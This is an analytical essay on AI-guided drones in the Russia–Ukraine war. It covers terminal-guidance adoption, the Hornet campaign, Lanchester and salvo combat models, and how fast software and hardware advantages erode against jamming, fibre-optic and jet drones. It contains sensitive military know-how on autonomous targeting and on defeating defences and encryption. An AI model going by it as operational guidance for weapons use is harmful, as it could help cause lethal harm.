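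The current share of drones with guidance has to be estimated from makers' figures. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported in July that Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month. That same month, the Ukrainian maker Skyfall and Auterion, a Swiss-American software company, began delivering 50,000 German-funded Shrike drones with terminal guidance, according to Janes (2026), a defence publisher. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, and the Shrike deliveries take five months, the two programmes would supply 30,000 to 100,000 guided drones a month. That would be 8 to 27 percent of Ukraine's 2025 output of FPV drones, which was about 375,000 a month on Molloy's figures.

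Other companies' modules would raise the share of drones with guidance, while growth in total production since 2025 would lower it. A tenth to a quarter is a reasonable rough estimate for the second half of 2026. At CSIS's rates, this gives an average of 0.21 to 0.30 hits per drone, or 1.4 to 2 times the hits of a fleet with no guidance. Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most front-line drones would have similar systems within six to nine months, which was too optimistic if this estimate is even roughly right.

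One reason may be that fibre-optic drones deal with jamming well enough. They now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*). In the illustrative chain, suppose a cable raises the chance of keeping guidance from 0.3 to 0.9, while the pilot still hits 70 percent of the time. The success rate becomes 0.34, or 2.9 drones per success. Good software brings the number down to 2.2, so the cable provides most of the reduction.

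Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). Crews upload video of each strike, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, check it. This makes the tally much better evidence than an interview. However, a hit doesn't always destroy the target, and units have an incentive to report every hit because verified ones earn them points towards new equipment.

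October's total is 2.4 times January's. For terminal guidance alone to explain the increase, about 36 percent of drones would have needed a module by October at CSIS's rates, even assuming that none had one in January, which is certainly wrong. That share is higher than the makers' figures suggest, so larger numbers of drones and crews probably account for much of the increase. A monthly count of launches would settle the question, because dividing hits by launches gives the success rate.

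### The Hornet

The strongest evidence of AI-guided drones being used in large numbers comes from behind the Russian front. The Hornet is a small fixed-wing drone made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It has a polystyrene body and a two-metre wingspan, carries 4.5 kilograms and costs about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a republished France 24 investigation. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, which works out to about 110 a day.

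A crew can set up a Hornet drone in a few minutes and uses automated flight to get it past the jamming along the front, according to the Ukrainian news outlet NV. Most Hornets follow a route programmed before launch, but operators fly some directly, according to 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026). Over a Russian supply road, the onboard software searches for vehicles, marks one and steers the drone into it. Pilots also use Ukraine's FP-1 and FP-2 drones to hunt on these roads, but they control them by satellite or radio, and jamming can interrupt the signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026).

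An officer of the First Azov Corps, which began the campaign, described it in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. The program can find and attack a target without help, but the corps requires an operator to approve each strike. It isn't clear how often other units use the fully automatic mode. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the exact role of AI in the Hornet remained unclear.

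Some reports put the Hornet's success rate above 80 percent, a figure that comes from a Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones. The rate is probably an overestimate, because Russians see a burning truck more easily than a drone that crashed in a field 50 kilometres away, though they have no obvious reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's success. The videos that Ukrainian units publish have the same bias. At 80 percent, 10,000 Hornets would score 8,000 hits at a cost of $7,500 per hit. At 40 percent, they would score 4,000 at $15,000 per hit, which is still a good price for destroying a loaded fuel tanker.

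Much of the Hornet's value comes from its range, which depends more on hardware than on guidance. The standard model reaches about 50 kilometres. Ukrainian units changed the engine and added satellite terminals, and the officer said that their drones could now reach 250 kilometres. Destroying a car close to the front might deprive Russia of 40 litres of fuel, while a tanker further back carries several tonnes, so the same success rate is worth far more against tankers. The officer also estimated that jamming made up only about 10 percent of the Russian effort against drones. Much of the rest consists of nets, interceptor drones and soldiers with shotguns, and software that withstands jamming doesn't protect a drone from these.

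Success rates can also fall. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reported in June 2026 that the FP-1's rate might be recovering after a long and steep decline. An army that planned its purchases around last year's rate could run short of drones.

Events in Ukraine, a newsletter sceptical of the Hornet campaign, cites one analyst's estimate that drones hit at most 1 to 5 percent of the vehicles on key roads. That would be tolerable as a share of all the trucks used over several months, but severe as a risk on every journey, because a truck facing a 3 percent risk each time has a 60 percent chance of being hit within 30 trips. The newsletter also reports the view of Strana, a Ukrainian news outlet, that mid-range strikes would have to increase by tens or hundreds of times to make a big difference at the front. If the Hornet already succeeds 80 percent of the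 time, perfect software would increase hits by only a quarter, so an increase on Strana's scale would have to come almost entirely from building and launching more drones.

### Fewer flights and shorter training

Fewer failed attacks also save people's time, which may matter more to Ukraine than saving drones. CSIS describes the Ukrainian military's central aim as removing soldiers from direct combat, because Russia has many more soldiers. Suppose four people spend half an hour on each FPV flight, including preparation. Raising the success rate from 0.15 to 0.75 would cut the time per success from about 13 person-hours to less than three.

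Guidance software also lets an army use less skilled pilots. Learning to use it takes between 30 minutes and a day, while learning to hit a moving vehicle by hand takes many hours of flying. On CSIS's figures, an ordinary pilot with a guidance module does better than a highly skilled one without it. An army could replace lost pilots much sooner and keep its best ones for woodland or heavily jammed areas. Complete beginners would still have to learn to navigate, find a target and bring the drone within range before flying in combat.

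The larger saving comes when one crew can control several drones. The Azov officer said that automatic targeting already allowed this with the Hornet. The number of hits is then:

hits per day = crews × launches per crew × success rate

If 1,000 crews each launch ten drones a day, they score 1,500 hits at a success rate of 0.15 and 7,500 at 0.75, using 10,000 drones in both cases. If each crew could also fly three drones at once without losing accuracy, the total would reach 22,500 hits, but the crews would use 30,000 drones a day. That is about 11 million a year, more than twice the number of FPV drones that Ukraine made in 2025. In practice, an operator who has to approve every strike can watch only a limited number of screens, and someone still has to arm each drone by hand.

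## When better machines offset larger numbers

For a weapon that flies only once, accuracy and output trade one for one. If an army launches drones as fast as its factories deliver them, then:

successes per day = production rate × p

where p is again the success rate. An army that builds 10,000 drones a day and succeeds with 30 percent of them scores 3,000 successes. A rival that builds 5,000 can match it at 60 percent, and one that builds 3,000 would have to succeed every time.

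The trade is this simple because a one-way drone is used up in a single flight, whether or not it hits. But a ground robot with a gun, or a drone that drops grenades and flies home, can fight again the next day. Destroying one also prevents the losses it would have caused later, and under some conditions that makes numbers worth much more than quality.

### Lanchester's square and linear laws

The standard models of this kind of fighting are named after Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published them during the First World War. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, traces their main result to 1902, when J. V. Chase, a US Navy lieutenant, derived it for gunfire between warships.

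Suppose one side has A machines and the other has B. Each of A's machines destroys α enemy machines a day, and each of B's destroys β. Each side's losses then depend on how many machines the other side has:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A's fleet changes. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates, which gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

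αA² − βB² = constant

Under the square law, a side's fighting strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its machines and to the square of their number. If side A starts with more fighting strength than side B, only B's numbers can fall to zero, so A wins. A side with half as many machines needs them to be four times as effective to break even, and a side with a third as many needs them to be nine times as effective.

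In MacKay's example, a force has half as many machines as its enemy, but each is three times as effective. It loses, and the enemy still has half its machines left. If the smaller force can fight the enemy's two halves one after the other, it wins with 58 percent of its own machines left.

Extra machines also reduce the winner's losses. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) calculates the break-even force by multiplying the number of enemy machines by the square root of their advantage in effectiveness. Against 1,000 machines that are each twice as effective, a commander needs about 1,414 to break even. A commander who sends 1,500 wins but loses 1,000 of them. Sending 2,000 reduces the losses to about 590, because the larger force destroys the enemy's machines sooner.

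The square law assumes that every machine can fire at every enemy machine, and that crews notice at once when a target is destroyed and switch to another. When machines fight in separate duels, or fire blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding, extra machines don't bring the same cumulative advantage. The losses on both sides then depend on both fleets:

dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

The constant is now αA − βB, so under this linear law a side with half as many machines needs only twice the effectiveness. MacKay adds a case that resembles some uses of advanced weapons, in which a few superior machines face a crowd of weaker ones. The superior machines find targets easily, while the weaker ones get in each other's way or can't all come within range. The early part of the battle is therefore closer to the linear law, even though both sides aim their fire.

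"Effectiveness" includes toughness as well as firepower. Chase's version of the square law, as Hughes presents it, multiplies a ship's firepower by its staying power (the number of hits it can take before it stops fighting). A ship with twice the firepower and twice the staying power is therefore four times as effective. Guidance software can double the number of shots that hit and help a machine dodge, but it can't thicken the machine's armour.

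### Adding production

In a long war, factories keep replacing the losses. If A's factories deliver P_A machines a day and B's deliver P_B, the square-law equations become:

dA/dt = P_A − βB

dB/dt = P_B − αA

To see who wins, define u = √α·A − √β·B, which is positive when A is stronger under the square law and negative when B is. Substituting the two equations gives:

du/dt = √α·P_A − √β·P_B + √(αβ)·u

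If both sides start with equal fighting strength, u is zero and only the production terms remain. If B builds twice as many machines a day as A, A falls behind unless √α is at least twice √β, which means each of A's machines has to be at least four times as effective as each of B's. At that ratio, the two sides start with equal strength if A has half as many machines as B, or if both have none.

The last term makes any lead grow. If each machine on both sides destroys one enemy machine every 50 days, and production is equal, a lead in strength doubles about every 35 days. A large enough stockpile can therefore beat a larger industry. With equally effective machines, A wins if:

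A's initial lead in machines > (P_B − P_A) ÷ α

If B builds 100 more machines a day than A and α is 0.02 (one kill per machine every 50 days), A needs an initial lead of more than 5,000 machines. With a smaller lead, B's extra production lets it catch up before A can win the war.

Under the linear law, the side with fewer factories needs less of an advantage in effectiveness to compensate. The same steps show that αA − βB changes by αP_A − βP_B a day, so a side outproduced two to one needs only twice the effectiveness. No term makes the lead grow by itself, so a small advantage accumulates steadily.

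These results assume constant rates. Taylor (1982), in *Theoretical analysis of the general linear model for Lanchester-type combat*, also solved the equations for rates that change over time, but found the solutions too complicated to give any insight into combat.

The square law with steady production has no stable stalemate, since the smallest lead grows until one side is gone. A version by the political scientist Ian Bellany, set out in Florida State University's *War Duration*, allows one. Each side has a maximum force size, perhaps because its crews are limited, and it replaces losses faster the further it falls below that maximum. If both sides replace losses fast enough relative to the rate at which the enemy destroys machines, their fleets settle at a steady size. For example, if each side makes up 5 percent of its shortfall a day and each machine destroys 0.02 enemy machines a day,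 both fleets level off at 71 percent of their maximum and the fighting goes on indefinitely.

### Salvos and interceptors

Lanchester's equations treat fire as a continuous stream, which suits guns better than missiles. Missiles arrive in a burst, and the defender tries to shoot them down before they hit. Hughes, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, modelled a single burst, or salvo:

ships put out of action = (accurate missiles fired − missiles shot down) ÷ hits needed per ship

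The defence stops every accurate missile until it reaches its limit, and every one after that hits. Suppose three ships each fire eight accurate missiles at three others, which can each shoot down six. The defenders shoot down 18 of the 24 missiles, and the other six hit. If two hits put a ship out of action, all three defenders are out of action. If each defender could shoot down seven missiles, the damage would fall by half, and if each could shoot down eight, there would be none. Hughes calls such situations unstable, because a small change in either side's abilities can reverse the result.

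He also found that numbers were the most consistently valuable attribute. To match a force twice as large, each ship in the smaller force needs twice the striking power, twice the defensive fire and twice the staying power.

A similar subtraction works for a drone raid. If each interceptor gets one shot, at a different drone:

drones that get through = incoming drones − interceptors × p

Suppose 100 drones attack a city defended by 40 interceptors. At a success rate of 80 percent, the interceptors destroy 32 drones and 68 get through. Software that raised the rate to 95 percent would destroy six more, leaving 62. Keeping the old software and adding 20 interceptors would leave only 52. Even if all 40 original interceptors hit their targets, 60 drones would still get through. The gap between the two success rates is realistic, since Ukraine's interceptor drones average 70 percent against Shahed-type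 drones and some AI-assisted units report up to 95 percent, according to Kasapoğlu (2026), in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*.

Better software makes a much bigger difference once interceptors are plentiful:

| Interceptors against 100 drones | Get through at 0.8 | Get through at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 68 | 62 |
| 60 | 52 | 43 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 200 (two per drone) | 4 | 0.25 |

With 40 interceptors, raising the success rate from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the number of drones that get through by 9 percent. With 200, the reduction is 94 percent, assuming that the two shots at each drone fail independently. If crews can see whether the first shot missed before they fire again, they can get the same result as with 200 interceptors by using about 120 at a success rate of 0.8, or 105 at 0.95.

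Software can also make a small stock of interceptors more effective by choosing better targets. Only about 60 percent of the Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in late 2025 were strike drones, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). The rest were decoys, meant mainly to waste the defenders' ammunition. In a raid of 100 drones with that mix, 40 interceptors that can't tell the difference would destroy about 19 strike drones at a success rate of 0.8, and 41 would get through. If the defenders could recognise and ignore every decoy, only 28 would get through. Adding 20 interceptors without improving recognition would let about 31 through. Perfect recognition is unlikely, and some decoys carry small explosive charges, so they could still do damage if ignored.

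### Tests on battle records

Lanchester's laws have a poor record of fitting land battles. Their best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, where American forces captured a Japanese island. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) fitted the square law to the daily number of American troops, adding a term for reinforcements equivalent to the production term above. By the fitted rates, each Japanese defender put about five times as many opponents out of action per day as each American did. Under the square law, the Americans needed about 2.3 times as many men to offset that. They first landed 54,000 men against 21,500 defenders, or 2.5 times as many, and then landed another 19,000.

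This extremely close fit doesn't show that the square law is right. Stymfal repeated the work in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (2022) and scored each model by R², the share of the variation in the data that the model accounts for. The square law scored 0.994 and the linear law 0.903. A "logarithmic" law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, scored 0.941. Many models between these laws also scored above 0.99. Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese force, so a model only has to reproduce the American curve and the Japanese totals at the start and end.

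Historians have daily figures for both sides at Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, and in the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic Lanchester laws fitted either battle well or consistently outperformed the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also rejected the square and linear laws for the Ardennes.

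The square law implies that as the Soviet force at Kursk grew relative to the German one, Soviet losses should have shrunk relative to German losses. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, found the opposite, with a correlation of 0.70 between the ratio of forces and the ratio of losses. One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting, so troop numbers depend on expected losses as well as affecting actual ones. Pincombe and his co-authors doubt that this explains the whole pattern. They also found that, on most days, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers were in the battle. The number of soldiers was therefore a bad measure of how much shooting they did, and the number of drones could mislead in the same way.

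Hughes gives two reasons why the square law suits naval battles better than land battles. Defenders on land gain an advantage from terrain and prepared positions, while warships have no terrain to use as cover. Fire on land also often works by pinning soldiers down without killing them. But he cites a study of past naval battles which found that simple models could reproduce the results only when the analyst already knew facts such as how many shots hit. Without those facts, even a very detailed model couldn't predict the winner.

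Air combat is perhaps the closest comparison for drones that fight other drones, and Lanchester had aircraft in mind. Johnson and MacKay (2011) fitted general equations to the daily flights and losses of 1940 in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*. In their best fit, losses on both sides rose roughly in line with the number of German flights. Under the square law, German losses would have risen with the number of British flights. Combined data from several air campaigns also did not support the idea that massed aircraft are disproportionately effective, according to *How far can mathematical models of war and combat be trusted?*, a summary of MacKay's work for the Research Excellence Framework, a British review of university research.

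### Shahed raids of different sizes

If the salvo model holds for long-range drones, the share that hits should rise with the size of the raid once the defence reaches its limit.

The figures for individual nights suggest the reverse. In four large raids in December 2025, each combined with missiles, Russia launched a total of about 2,270 Shahed-type drones. Anokhin counts 172 hits, a rate of just under 8 percent. On the rest of the month's nights the rate was 25 percent, and he reports that raids of 100 to 200 drones have reached 40 to 50 percent. There are exceptions, such as the night of December 13–14, when only 7 percent of 138 drones hit.

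The higher share of decoys in large raids explains little of the gap in hit rates. For strike drones alone, the hit rate was still 14 percent in the four large raids, compared with 40 percent on the other nights.

Distance could explain much more. Large raids often go deep into Ukraine, while many smaller ones attack places near the front or the border, such as Kharkiv, Sumy and Odesa, where defenders have less time to respond. If defenders shot down a fifth of the remaining drones every 100 kilometres, 80 percent would survive 100 kilometres but only 26 percent would survive 600. That would produce a threefold gap even if the size of the raid made no difference. The hit rate rose from 11.5 to 16.5 percent in August 2025, when Russia concentrated on nearby targets. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, an earlier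 report in the same series as Anokhin's, suggests distance as the reason. In the largest raids of June and July, the rate was sometimes only about 3 percent.

The hit rate also doesn't capture part of the purpose of a large raid. Anokhin argues that the drones serve mainly to exhaust the air defences so that more of the expensive missiles get through. A drone that draws an interceptor away from a missile serves that purpose, but it counts as a failure in his figures.

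Monthly totals can overstate the effect of launching more drones. Between January and December 2025, Russia's launches roughly doubled, from 2,629 to 5,131 a month, and the hit rate rose from 3.4 to 17.3 percent. Over the same year, Russia also added antennas that resist jamming, and fitted more drones with cameras and radio modems so that operators could steer them around defences. The higher hit rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the defence was running out of capacity.

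Analysts disagree about what this means for raid size. Anokhin thinks the most important reason for Russia's higher hit rate is its constant use of many drones, which depletes the defences. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that tracks the raids, noted fewer nights with more than 400 drones in early 2026 than in the previous autumn. It presumed Russia had found that larger raids didn't get through any better.

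Later figures show that a defence can keep up with a growing attack. In December 2025, Ukraine failed to intercept 987 drones, by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's count. In April 2026, Russia launched a record 6,583 drones, and Ukraine shot down 88 percent of all incoming drones and missiles, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fired Record Number of Drones at Ukraine in April*. About 800 weren't shot down, fewer than in December, even though Russia launched 28 percent more drones.

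A fair test of the salvo model would compare raids of different sizes on the same city within a few weeks, with a similar mix of decoys and missiles. Until someone does that, the nightly figures can't show whether sending more drones raises or lowers each drone's chance of hitting its target.

### Which law fits which fighting

The models give different answers for a side that its enemy outproduces two to one:

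| Kind of fighting | Closest model | What the smaller producer needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One-way drones against ground targets | Production × success rate | Twice the success rate |
| Interceptors against a raid larger than their number | Subtraction | Twice the success rate, impossible if the enemy's model would already exceed 50 percent |
| Reusable machines fighting duels or firing at hidden enemies | Linear law | Twice the effectiveness |
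| Reusable machines that can all reach one another and switch targets | Square law | Four times the effectiveness |
| Warships exchanging missiles | Salvo model | Twice the striking power, defensive fire and staying power |

Most drone fighting in Ukraine belongs in the first two rows. The two sides' drones don't meet as fleets in a single battle, so the square law is a poor guide to how many drones an army needs.

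Lanchester's square law may apply better to drone crews than to the drones, because crews that survive can fly again the next day. If both sides' drones hunt the other's crews, the side with more crews can find and attack more of them each day, and then faces fewer attacks itself. But crews hide and spread out, which brings the fighting closer to the linear law.

Better software could instead make numbers count for more. A program that shares every sighting with every crew, and redirects drones as soon as one destroys a target, creates the conditions that the square law assumes.

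Larger numbers can't practically make up for some differences in quality. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one swarm of drones defending against another. When the defenders' weapons fell below a certain range, the attacking swarm became as dangerous as one 10 to 100 times its size. A defender could hardly build enough extra drones to compensate, but a modest increase in range would solve the problem. The critical range comes from one simulated scenario, so it isn't an estimate for real drones.

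Even for a single scenario, the number of machines needed depends heavily on how losses are modelled. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) calculated how many defenders were needed to protect a valuable target from 50 attackers. With stronger attackers, one loss model gave 52 defenders and another gave 65. With stronger defenders, the first model gave 37 and the second gave 30.

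Lanchester's equations also leave out the search for the enemy. Hughes shows why searching matters with an example based on a rough rule from 1942, that one aircraft carrier's planes could put one enemy carrier out of action. If a fleet of three carriers finds a fleet of two and strikes first, it wins without loss. But if the smaller fleet finds the larger one and strikes first, only one of the three carriers can still fight, so in this example finding the enemy first outweighs a 50 percent advantage in numbers.

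In the basic equations, each side's effectiveness is constant. But when Stymfal calculated the Japanese rate at Iwo Jima day by day, it varied widely and tended to fall over the 36 days of fighting. An army that needs software to make each machine four times as effective has to maintain that advantage for as long as the enemy outproduces it.

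## How long a software lead lasts against an adapting enemy

Soldiers start learning about a new weapon the first time the enemy uses it on them. They see what it hits, record its radio signals and take apart any that crash. Engineers then design a countermeasure, which programmers write or factories build. The weapon's success rate falls until its makers change something, and the cycle begins again.

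The Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, went through this cycle quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that 70 percent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. After six weeks only 6 percent did, because Russia had adapted its jamming while the shell stayed the same. Gun crews then needed about 17 shells per hit, up from 1.4.

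Image recognition spread more slowly. Russia first used it on the Lancet-3 attack drone in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukraine demonstrated drones with the same ability in March 2024, roughly four to nine months later.

### Answers in code

The quickest counters need no new parts. The Vector, a reconnaissance drone made by the German company Quantum Systems, has radio software that looks for another frequency and switches to it when the first is jammed. CSIS reports that the drone does this automatically, so the crew can get past a jammer within a single flight. But the software can only choose among frequencies the radio supports. Skydio's X2 had a fixed-frequency radio and could not switch, and FPV crews who changed bands after 2023 needed different radios and antennas.

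Better software can also make the enemy's next countermeasure more expensive. CSIS reports that developers have extended the distance at which drones recognise a target from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. A jammer beside the target has to break the radio link before the pilot locks on. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so, other things being equal, breaking the link at one kilometre takes about 11 times as much power as at 300 metres. Russia would have to build a bigger jammer for each vehicle it wanted to protect, while the new software costs almost nothing per drone.

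Russian crews can respond with new camouflage and decoys, which force Ukrainian developers to retrain the program. Neither side needs a new factory to do this, and the advantage goes to whichever side collects data and retrains faster.

### Cables against jamming

Jammers don't work against a drone whose commands travel through a glass fibre. Russia began using fibre-optic drones in mid-2024. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers worked on them alongside image recognition so that they wouldn't have to wait for that technology to mature. The idea came from wire-guided missiles, which are decades old, and the drones were simple enough to manufacture in large numbers. The technology wasn't secret, yet in June 2025 Ukraine was still racing to catch up with Russian production.

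Reliable figures for the share of drones that now use fibre are hard to find. The 70 percent that Vivdych reported in September 2026 covers only Ukraine's National Guard. In April, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia, but gave no source. Both reports could be right, since the Guard may use more fibre than other units and the figures are more than four months apart.

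No update to a jammer can stop fibre-optic drones, so a defender has to use nets, guns or interceptors. But an army can only use these drones if it can get the fibre. Launching 10,000 drones a day, each carrying 10 kilometres of fibre, would use 100,000 kilometres a day. Taiwan's Central News Agency reports in *俄烏戰爭光纖無人機發展受矚 俄中合作增威脅* (2026) that China has more than 60 percent of the world's optical-fibre capacity and cooperates with Russia on fibre-optic drones.

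### Faster Shaheds

Russia also used new hardware to get past Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine flew nearly 55 percent more interceptor missions in March than in February, and that by May its interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones. Russian launches then dropped noticeably. But Russia sent about 350 jet-powered Shaheds in June and 1,500 in July, so a new threat arrived in large numbers within about four months of the jump in interceptor flights.

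The first Shaheds flew at about 185 kilometres an hour. Jet-powered versions can reach 600, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H*. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h* that a Ukrainian lawmaker thinks the newest may reach 1,000. The fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reach 300 to 400, according to the Associated Press report *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (ABC News, 2026).

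An interceptor that is slower than its target can't catch it from behind and has to meet it from ahead. This limits how far the crew can be from the drone's path:

greatest distance from path = detection distance × interceptor speed ÷ drone speed

Suppose a crew detects a drone 30 kilometres away and immediately launches an interceptor that flies at 350 kilometres an hour. The interceptor can reach a drone flying at 600 kilometres an hour only if the drone's path passes within 17.5 kilometres of the crew. If the drone flies at 1,000, the limit falls to 10.5 kilometres. The real distances are shorter, because the interceptor also has to climb. A defender therefore needs more crews to cover the same area against faster drones, even if every interceptor hits.

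Software can help by detecting drones earlier or predicting their paths. Ukrainian air defences already use AI and electronic warfare to steer incoming drones into narrow corridors. But the interceptors that eight Ukrainian companies described last winter as ready for jet drones proved unready in combat. Mukhina (2026), in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*, reports that even speed wasn't enough to catch them. Manufacturers are now building jet engines for interceptors and training AI to guide the chase, and one new interceptor has a cooling system to stop its batteries overheating.

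Altitude also limits what a software update can do. Zvook's developers can train its acoustic stations to recognise a jet engine, but the stations detect drones only up to 4.8 kilometres away and cruise missiles up to 6.9. Jet Shaheds can fly at 7 to 10 kilometres, according to NV's *Russian jet Shaheds fly too high for short-range air defenses* (2026), so by these figures a jet Shahed could pass directly over a station undetected.

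Russia also changed its tactics, which took very few resources. It now sends three or four jet drones, sometimes as many as ten, roughly every half hour, according to Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). Kyiv had 13 air-raid alerts on August 27. Ukraine shot down 95 to 98 percent of propeller-driven Shaheds in the winter, but stopped only 79 percent of all drones on August 31.

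### Ukraine's recovery

By July 21, defence companies were already racing to develop faster interceptors (Bryan-Low, 2026, *As Russia deploys jet-powered Shaheds, companies turn to faster interceptor drones*). Ukraine shot down about 55 percent of jet drones in September. By late October, it was shooting down nearly 60 percent of Geran-4s, one of the jet models (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*). On December 6, the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of jet drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

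Much of this recovery depends on fighter aircraft. Drapatyi said F-16s shoot down 40 percent of the jet drones. If he meant 40 percent of those destroyed, all the other defences together stop about 48 of every 100. He also said Ukraine had trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles for its fighters. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) argues that jet drones mainly threaten the cheap defences that keep the whole air defence system affordable.

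A higher interception rate doesn't reduce the damage by the same proportion if the enemy also launches more drones. President Zelensky reported around September 27 that Russia had launched 2,730 jet drones that month, or about 710 a week. At a 55 percent interception rate, roughly 320 a week got through. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent and failed to shoot down 255, which implies about 1,100 launches.

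Ukraine roughly halved the share of jet drones that got past its defenses, from 45 to 23 percent, but the number getting past each week fell by only about a fifth. If the interception rate had stayed at 55 percent, about 500 would have got past in the November week. Russia appears to have offset much of Ukraine's improvement by launching more drones, though a single week can be unusual, and Russia launched around 800 jet drones in four days in late August. According to Russian documents that Zelensky cited, Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

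### How software leaks

An enemy can often match a program without stealing it. Ukrainian developers save time and money by building on open-source computer vision, which Russian developers can download just as easily. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) describes a Ukrainian hobbyist who built two working models that recognise targets in FPV footage. He worked without a team or budget, using free tools and Google Colab, an online computing service. His models may be far from robust enough to last a winter at the front, but the basic method isn't secret.

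Captured drones can reveal the rest. A drone that hits its target usually destroys its autonomy module, but one that misses may land with the module intact. An army that launches 10,000 guided drones a day with a 75% success rate has 2,500 failures. If the enemy recovers a working module from 1% of them, its engineers get 25 modules a day to study.

Encryption makes it harder for enemy engineers to read the program on a captured drone module. The module stores its program in scrambled form and needs a key to unscramble it. Because the drone has to work without a radio link, the key has to be on board or come from the crew before take-off. A skilled engineer may still be able to extract the key from the chip or read the program while it is running.

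But encryption protects only the file. If engineers can get a captured module to run, they can show its camera hundreds of pictures of tanks with different nets and paint, and record which ones it follows. They would learn which camouflage defeats the program without reading any of its code. They could also use its responses to train a model of their own, much as Tesla used its large driving model to train a smaller one.

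Staff and thieves can bypass the drone's encryption. Developers keep readable code and keys on their own computers, where an intruder could copy them, and engineers who change jobs take their know-how with them. The Ministry of Defence's protected training system reduces the risk of theft, because companies can use its combat footage without taking a copy away.

### Copying a design and matching its output

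CSIS concludes that an enemy can copy a hardware design within weeks, while encryption significantly slows its development of equivalent software. The hardware claim is plausible for a small drone, since an engineer can see and measure its parts and can learn a good deal even from a wreck. Ukraine records every component it recovers from jet Shaheds, including serial numbers, mainly to trace the suppliers. The drones it examined had just under 100 foreign components each, according to NV's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026).

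The claim about software deserves more caution, because some of CSIS's interviewees sell such software and have an interest in presenting it as hard to copy. Russia also had image recognition on the Lancet before Ukraine demonstrated its own, so encryption can't have preserved a Ukrainian lead in that basic function. It is probably more useful for protecting a model trained on a large collection of combat footage, which open-source tools don't provide. Encryption that takes six months to break is good enough if developers replace their model every three months.

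An enemy that copies a hardware design also has to build the machines. In late August, an unnamed Ukrainian official said that Ukraine already had drones that could shoot down the newest jet Shaheds, but only a few hundred of the thousands it needed, according to Meduza. Manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough interceptors and training their pilots could take up to six months. In September, a Ukrainian military spokesperson credited the Russians with knowing how to scale (Mukhina, 2026, *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale*). Russian developers had a similar delay with their Tyuvik, a light attack drone with terminal guidance. They first presented it in June 2024 and announced serial production eleven months later, in May 2025.

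Suppose an army copies an enemy drone in one month. It starts at 300 drones a month and doubles its output every two months, while the enemy keeps making 3,000 a month. It needs another 6.6 months to match the enemy's production rate. Cutting the copying time to a week would save only about three weeks of the 7.6 months.

An enemy that already has compatible machines can use a copied guidance program without waiting to build new hardware. Hardware designs may leak sooner, but a software leak can remove an advantage much faster, so encryption is worth having even if it only delays the enemy.

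### Short leads and slow roll-outs

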